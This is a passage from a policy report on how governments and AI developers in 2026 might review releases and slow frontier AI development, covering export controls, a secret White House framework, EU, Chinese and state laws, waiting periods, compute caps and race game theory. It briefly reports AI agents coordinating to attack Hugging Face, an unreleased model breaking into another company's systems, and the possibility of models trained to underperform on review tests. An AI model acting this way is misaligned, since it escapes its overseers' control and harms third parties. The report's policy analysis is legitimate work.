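- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. Officials might have scored it higher, but they and Anthropic would then have been arguing about a number with a known meaning. One weakness of the scale as a basis for regulation is that the companies writing it want to keep selling their models.

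### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

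OpenAI agreed even though nobody cited a law, and the restricted preview lasted about two weeks. That is a small delay. A staged release is easy to defend for a model with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI might have chosen one anyway.

It is much harder to say whether OpenAI was free to refuse. The government had used export law against OpenAI's closest rival twelve days earlier, without giving detailed reasons, and could presumably have done so again. No published evidence shows that anybody threatened OpenAI, but the same request is harder to refuse when it comes from an official who has recently shut down a competitor's product.

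### A framework that nobody outside can read

The review framework was due on 1 August. The White House announced that it had met the deadline, but wouldn't say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Leading developers met officials at the White House a few days later. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that they might have to follow rules they hadn't seen (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

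On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News reported that month that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it remained so in October.

The government says companies cooperate voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release. The order's text supports this, and a White House official has denied that the administration approves releases. There are also good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. Publishing the details could also show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA most.

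Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects that the process leaves too much to officials' discretion. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she proposes testing any such framework by whether a developer, a business customer and a member of Congress could all answer five questions about it.

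Developers should first be able to tell what makes a model covered. Currently, the NSA director decides using a classified benchmark. A developer can ask about a particular model but can't work out the answer before training ends. De Mooy points out that encryption export rules solved a similar problem decades ago. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods secret.

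The nearest equivalent for AI would be a compute threshold. De Mooy considers one useful only for deciding which models to examine, because a company can keep a training run just below the threshold, better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, and a final stage of training that uses little compute can add abilities without crossing the threshold. She would combine the threshold with tests of dangerous abilities and checks on how widely people will use the model and whether its weights will be public.

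Her second question is how long a review can last and what happens when the time runs out. The order allows up to 30 days, but the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when that period begins, whether officials can extend it and what happens if they haven't finished. De Mooy wants release to go ahead at the deadline unless the government names the law that allows it more time and gives its reasons. Like the pre-1962 drug rule, that default suits hosted models but not published weights.

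She considers the choice of early users the least examined part of the process and perhaps the most important. About 100 organisations had access in the summer, under unpublished criteria. A bank or software company on the list can find the holes in its software weeks before a competitor that isn't, so the government is influencing competition whether or not it means to. Universities, small firms and civil society groups probably have nobody to argue their case at the White House.

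A developer that disagrees with a decision has no formal way to appeal, and the executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. Calling the arrangement voluntary makes an appeal harder, because officially there is no decision to challenge. Anthropic negotiated an end to its restrictions in 18 days, but it had lawyers, staff in Washington and a product that large American companies wanted back. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, a stated process for lifting restrictions and an appeal to a different authority, as companies already have in aviation and medicines.

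The public has found out very little so far about the government's reviews of models. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy would settle for information that wouldn't help a hacker: yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction.

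Based on what is public, the order partly answers the first two questions and gives almost no answer to the others. The unpublished framework may answer more of them for the developers who have seen it, but that wouldn't help a hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 and lost access to the model without warning one Friday evening.

De Mooy also warns that any review of single models will miss dangers that come from many models working together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, shared messages and divided up the work, and a test of one model on its own might not have revealed this danger.

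### The White House accord

After the summer's break-ins, the government turned to what companies do before release. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

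1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike the executive order, the accord has checks that begin during training. They would apply to an unreleased model that attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. The accord includes a promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

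But the accord is about fixing faults, and none of its four layers gives anyone the power to set or delay a release date. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay within its limits. The accord's controls should detect that kind of fault, but another company could find it in its own model, promise to work on it and release the model anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

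The signatories had no deadlines until 3 December, when they agreed some with officials. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to CNA. The companies are to settle minimum internal standards by the end of January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are ready, although they can use that time to learn how each company operates. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, the weakness that Rosenbacke and colleagues identified in embedded evaluators.

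The signatories accept that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would at least let a regulator punish a company that skipped a step.

### Jay Clayton's three jobs

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

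The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it. If that period started with the announcement, the recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. The force is also supposed to keep America ahead in the technology, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). The two tasks may conflict. A single US agency once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because people doubted that it could do both.

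In November, Clayton also took over the White House cybersecurity office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. The office was involved in asking OpenAI for the staggered release, and the NSA director must consult its head before deciding which models are covered. Having one person in both jobs may reduce the confusion of the summer, when different parts of the government dealt with different companies. It also removes a check, since the director of national intelligence and the White House's cybersecurity chief might otherwise have disagreed about a model.

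### Powers to delay or stop a release

The European Union and China have AI-specific rules that let officials keep a model or service off the market. The American export power is older and more general. California and New York require companies to disclose information, but neither state's law lets an official block a model.

| Law | Who can delay, restrict or stop what | Stage | Ground | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
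| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreign nationals get access | Any | National security | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Once the model is on the market | Breach of the developer's duties, or serious risk across the EU | No recall known |
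| China's generative AI rules | The internet regulator can hold back a public service until it passes assessment and filing, or suspend it later | Before public launch, and after | Mostly content, also security and users' rights | Yes, routinely |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; disclosure and reporting only | At release, after incidents, and some internal use | Catastrophic risk | There is no power to stop a release |
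| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; disclosure and reporting only | At release and after incidents | Severe harm | Not in force until January 2027 |
| Pending federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act | Nobody until Congress passes one | n/a | n/a | No |

### Europe: release first, recall later

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

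A developer that has met its duties can release a model whenever it chooses, without permission. The Commission's strongest powers apply after release. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious and substantiated risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These measures are "requests" in the law, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

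A shutdown like Fable 5's would probably have taken longer under European law. The Commission can hold a structured discussion with the developer first, and the developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. These procedures address De Mooy's questions about thresholds and appeals much better, but the delay would matter a great deal if thousands of people were already using a model to break into hospitals.

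The European power is also weakest in the two situations where mistakes are hardest to undo. A recall can't retrieve published weights, and the law mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a developer's internal use.

### China: filing before launch

China has come closest to requiring government approval before release. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a company has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Although this step is called a filing, officials examine the service and can delay its release until they are satisfied. The Chinese technology company Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the whole public only at the end of August,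 after receiving clearance.

Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. People or software check a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. It mustn't refuse too many harmless questions, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

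This process has advantages over the American one. Companies know the pass marks before they apply, and the regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so, which shows that the requirement didn't prevent an industry from growing.

But the assessment mainly screens for what a chatbot might tell the public, starting with political content that the government forbids. It also covers discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. These checks don't show whether a model can break into a well-protected browser, so the assessment could pass a very capable hacking model that gave acceptable answers about politics and reject a harmless one.

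The rules also don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. China can therefore veto a public launch, but these rules don't let it veto internal use before the launch.

### California and New York: disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

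SB 53 is unusual in covering some internal use. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use themselves, so officials could learn about a dangerous model before any customer does. They couldn't order the company to stop using it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a missing or false report, but that is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

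New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise the developers.

Legislators in both states had wanted to ban some releases. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the later agreement with the governor removed it. Both states instead adopted rules about what companies must tell people.

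Disclosure laws can still influence timing, but only if somebody reads the documents and can act on them. A company that has published the conditions under which it would hold back a model will find it awkward to release one that fails them, and California can penalize it for a false statement about its framework. But the company can release the model if it first changes the framework and explains why, as Anthropic did in February.

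### What Congress could add

Several federal bills would fill part of the gap. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, using the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act is also pending.

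Even a modest law could improve on the present arrangement by specifying which official decides, how long the decision may take and where a company can appeal. It could also let an official restrict a dangerous model for everyone, instead of only for foreigners. The main argument against hurrying is that Congress might make the rules improvised over the summer permanent before anyone knows whether they made people safer.

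To limit that risk, De Mooy suggests that if the reviewing authority repeatedly fails to report on its work, its power should expire unless Congress renews it. Officials would then have a reason to keep records that outsiders could judge, including how many of the models they delayed turned out to need the delay.

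## How could the pace of development itself be limited?

A law that applied only to releases would not limit the speed of AI development, because developers use new models for research before releasing them. If a review delayed a model's release by 60 days, the company could keep using the model internally, and its successor might be half built by the time the approval arrived.

AI models already help a lot with AI development. METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Something similar seems to be happening at other companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four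 Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies can release several models close together for other reasons, so the dates are weak evidence of self-improvement, but such short gaps leave little time to examine one model before the next arrives.

A limit on pace therefore has to apply to training or to internal use. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed four main ways to do this: waiting periods, capability thresholds, caps on compute, and a pause required by law.

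### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, when he announced Anthropic's delayed training run, Amodei also published an outline for legislation with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
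3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host them.
4. **A speed limit.** A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing.** An agency could stop the training or use of models that reached set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three would mostly give officials the information they need to use the last two. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee, observes in his newsletter post *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the second and fifth together come close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a model from being built. He thinks this is the most far-reaching idea in the essay, although news coverage focused on the speed limit.

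Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day rule covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency increase it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

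A waiting period is easier to run than most regulation because officials mainly have to measure time, but somebody must decide when it starts. Developers save working copies of a model throughout training, and a nearly finished copy could do research before the official completion date. A company could also improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as "significantly greater capabilities", the phrase in Amodei's proposal.

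The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. A program that finds errors in training data may make the next model both safer and more capable. An honest company could struggle to classify such work, and a dishonest one could easily justify it as safety research.

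Nobody outside Anthropic enforces the 14 days. Embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic follows the rule if they can read the logs that record which model did which task. Securities law might also help. According to the same post, Anthropic told investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic did delay something. A law that required a wait could impose similar penalties for false reports about it.

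### Six generations of models

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a company builds six generations of models. The first takes 120 days, and each one helps build the next in half the time. The table shows when each generation would be ready, to the nearest day, with no waiting period and with a 60-day wait before work starts on each of the last five.

| Generation | Days of work | Ready without a wait | Ready with a 60-day wait |
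|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | day 120 | day 120 |
| 2 | 60 | day 180 | day 240 |
| 3 | 30 | day 210 | day 330 |
| 4 | 15 | day 225 | day 405 |
| 5 | 7.5 | day 233 | day 473 |
| 6 | 3.75 | day 236 | day 536 |

The wait matters less when development is slow. If every generation took 120 days, six would take 720 days without the wait and 1,020 with it, an increase of 42%. In the table, where each generation takes half as long to develop as the last, the wait more than doubles the total. It stretches the second generation from 60 days to 120 and the sixth from less than four days to almost 64. Without the wait, the halving would let any number of further generations arrive before day 240. That is physically impossible, but it shows why people worry about a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

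The 536-day figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all work on the next model stops during each wait. In practice, people and older models may keep working. Suppose a model one generation older does the same research at half the speed, and the company always uses the best model whose wait is over. The sixth generation would then be ready on day 345, and the waits would add about 109 days instead of 300.

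Later models would also arrive less than 60 days apart in this version, because older models would keep building new ones while the newest waited. A rule like Anthropic's therefore gives people time to study each model before it joins the research, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum time between models. A law could guarantee that only by restricting when a company may start the next training run.

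A more detailed forecast also predicts modest delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The modelling estimates how much each measure would postpone two milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
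| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle values from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait depends on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the 14-day rule could matter more than the six-week delay that made the news, if Anthropic keeps to it as development speeds up.

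Amodei himself seems to want more time than this. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide less than half a year of extra time. The agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the fifth principle would have to provide most of the extra time.

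### Capability thresholds

Under the fifth principle, progress would depend on safeguards rather than a fixed schedule. AI companies' own policies use the same method, but here a public agency would make the decision and could stop training as well as release.

In September, Amodei suggested either such thresholds or a limit on the compute that companies use for capability research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of merely slowing it down. Under thresholds, a company that solved the safety problem quickly could go ahead quickly. His preference fits the earlier finding that delay does little good unless people use it to reduce the risk.

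The disadvantage is that officials have to measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, and both are difficult to measure. A company can test a model less thoroughly than it could, or stop a training run just below the threshold and add abilities later with better tools. Mowshowitz notes that leading developers already test their models before release, and he doubts that mandatory tests would have "teeth" unless somebody explains what happens after a bad result. Amodei's answer is that the government should have the power to block such a model. But Lifland thinks using that power would require contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature, and he prefers caps on compute for now.

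Thresholds can redirect a company's resources without stopping its work completely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose such thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't sure that slowing down is worth the downsides, but they think the government should prepare now, because otherwise their preferred approach would be impossible to use if it became necessary.

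### OpenAI's version

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

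OpenAI would place the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave each correct word before seeing it. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has decided to publish its progress on it.

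A single number that all companies report would be useful, but perplexity has serious weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). Perplexity also fits the first principle poorly. Language models already predict text better than people do, so the score can rank models but can't measure how far a model's general intelligence exceeds a person's.

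OpenAI thinks the condition for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because a company that can't follow its model's behaviour will struggle to show that its other safeguards work.

The two essays differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants a law from Congress and an agency with the power to stop a training run. OpenAI proposes shared standards but gives the government no specific role, and it doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), so these details may be missing only because the plan is at an early stage. In September, he had called for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and suggested independent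 auditors (Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*).

OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, suggesting that developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. In the November essay, OpenAI also complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for an enforcer, because a shared standard that nobody checks would leave OpenAI with the same problem.

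### Caps on compute

A cap on compute would limit the resources used to develop AI systems, regardless of what the resulting systems can do. It could apply to a single training run or to all the compute a company uses for AI research, including experiments and automated researchers. If a company could still use unlimited compute to run automated researchers, a cap on single runs would do little to limit recursive self-improvement, whereas a cap on all research compute would slow those researchers directly.

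Officials could estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying four numbers:

Operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × share of time the chips are busy

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they were busy 40% of the time. An agency could check the number of chips in sales records and the running time in a data centre's logs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, so a government that wants to restrain development could put pressure on that supply chain.

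Companies could still get around a cap. A company can use the same chips to serve customers by day and run experiments at night, so an inspector would have to know how the chips were being used as well as how many there were. A company could also split the work between several firms or move it abroad. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed compute cap. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years the cap would allow models that would once have needed eight times the permitted compute.

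Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around its models and the computing power used to run them. Letting an agency update the thresholds would help, but they think the agency would find this difficult too. They would instead regulate large developers at the company level, as American law does with banks and insurers. Their objection is stronger against caps on training runs than against a cap on a company's total research compute, which would also count the compute used to run the models.

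The AI Futures Project is among the supporters of such caps, while Amodei has moved away from the idea. Parekh points out that a cap, unlike thresholds, would directly reduce demand for chips, which matters to Nvidia and its investors. Lifting a cap suddenly could create an overhang, so officials would do better to raise it in steps.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest American proposal would pause advanced AI development altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. In an earlier announcement, Sanders's office presented the plan as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to promises each had made at some point to stop or delay development if it became unsafe.

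The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU uses. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. A 2025 Senate bill, available on the U.S. Congress website, started at 10²⁶ and let the responsible secretary propose a new definition.

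During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already released. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

This would slow development much more than a waiting period would, but the bill has some practical problems. A ban on modifying systems could stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault, unless the law made an exception. The length of the pause would also depend on hiring, so a government that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one that liked AI could fill them quickly and write weak rules. Until the department was ready, prosecutors would presumably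 have to enforce the pause without its experts.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar have defined in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from before the bill's introduction, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their release at its introduction, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The first wording could have banned AGI, while the second might permit it. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

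Casar also said that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to "develop new AI instead of humans", so it addresses recursive self-improvement directly. A company could still try to stay just below 10²⁵ operations, or connect an unchanged model to more powerful tools. Deliberate evasion would be very risky, because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and a 10-year ban from the industry, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

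Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass. Both versions were still in committee, and they lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause to top the party's agenda. President Trump, who opposes sweeping regulation, could still veto any bill that passed.

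### Are the proposed limits strong enough?

Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. He replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). This is a little unfair, since Amodei was asking for a law, but Casar wants to ban the systems that Amodei only wants to approach more slowly. Representative Ro Khanna had made a similar complaint about the September essay, and asked for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)).

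Lifland supports the first three principles and the government's power to block models, and he finds the waiting period promising but too short. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

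Neither Amodei nor Lifland can prove his estimate, because nobody has aligned a superintelligent system. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful engineering can achieve, and he also runs an AI company. His view would justify a 90-day wait with the option to extend it, but on Lifland's view the same wait would be little more than useful practice.

Amodei claims that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to separate these claims by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, the disagreement would mostly be about whether others can be persuaded to stop, but if he said no, he would need a better argument that AI can be built safely.

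### Who would gain from the limits?

Other critics, including Brivael Le Pogam, fear that large developers would use the rules to shut newcomers out, or that nobody would keep the officials honest.

Amodei has tried to answer the first concern by exempting smaller companies. According to the technology site BestHub, his June proposal required testing only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The legal site Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses reducing the burden on small companies away from the frontier. These exemptions would protect a start-up that builds an app but not one about to catch up with Anthropic.

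How a waiting period affects competition depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law applied the same test to the whole industry, the leading company would have to wait but a challenger with a slightly weaker model would not, which would help the challenger catch up. If each company had to wait whenever it improved on its own previous model, the leader would keep more of its advantage. Thresholds are more likely to entrench large companies, which can more easily afford expensive safeguards.

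The concern about officials is harder to answer. Fist and colleagues say any policy they would recommend must avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland accepts that a power to block models would have "many huge problems", but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

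The American government has also shown that it can restrict models without a new law, so rejecting a formal power wouldn't stop it from restricting them informally. A fixed waiting period leaves officials the least room for favouritism, since they mostly have to check a date. Thresholds leave much more, because officials must judge whether each company's safeguards are good enough, and they might be more lenient with a company that has friends in the White House.

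## Can one company or country slow down alone?

A waiting period or a threshold works only on developers that someone can force to comply. If Anthropic delays a training run, OpenAI and Google can continue theirs, and if Congress made all three wait, Chinese developers could ignore the law. A developer that slows down alone might therefore fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer. How likely this is depends on what each side expects to gain from racing.

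### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B are competing to build very powerful AI first, and each chooses either to go slowly or to race. If only one races, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner went slowly and 30% if it raced. Both developers score zero if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner scores 100 and the loser scores 40. The table gives the average scores based on these invented numbers, with A's first.

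| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 66.5, 66.5 | 28, 70 |
| A races | 70, 28 | 49, 49 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (70 instead of 66.5) or races (49 instead of 28). B faces the same choice, so both race and each scores 49, although each would have scored 66.5 if both had gone slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A large lead changes the result. If A is so far ahead that it would win even at the slower pace, it scores 95 by going slowly and 70 by racing, so it slows down without anyone else's agreement. This works only while the delay is shorter than the lead.

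A credible check on the rival can also work. Suppose A and B have agreed to slow down, and if B catches A cheating, it will start racing early enough to make the contest even again. A then gets 49 from cheating if B notices and 70 if B doesn't, so cheating isn't worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. With these numbers, inspections could miss most cheating and still hold an agreement together.

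Keeping a slowdown going is much easier than stopping a race. If both sides have already slowed down, a penalty of only 3.5 points for racing is enough to keep them from starting again. A developer whose rival is still racing will slow down only if the penalty is more than 21 points.

The developers could also come to believe that winning an unsafe race is worth little. If they put the risk from racing at 40%, a developer that races against a slow rival scores 60, less than the 66.5 it gets if both go slowly. But if one races, the other still scores higher by racing too (42 instead of 24). Two developers that both understand the danger can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to stop. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors, which gives it another reason to keep going.

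### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can give up safety for speed. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

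A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, then a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and it would now win less safely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

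s = μ/(e·n)

or at total safety if that number is above 1.

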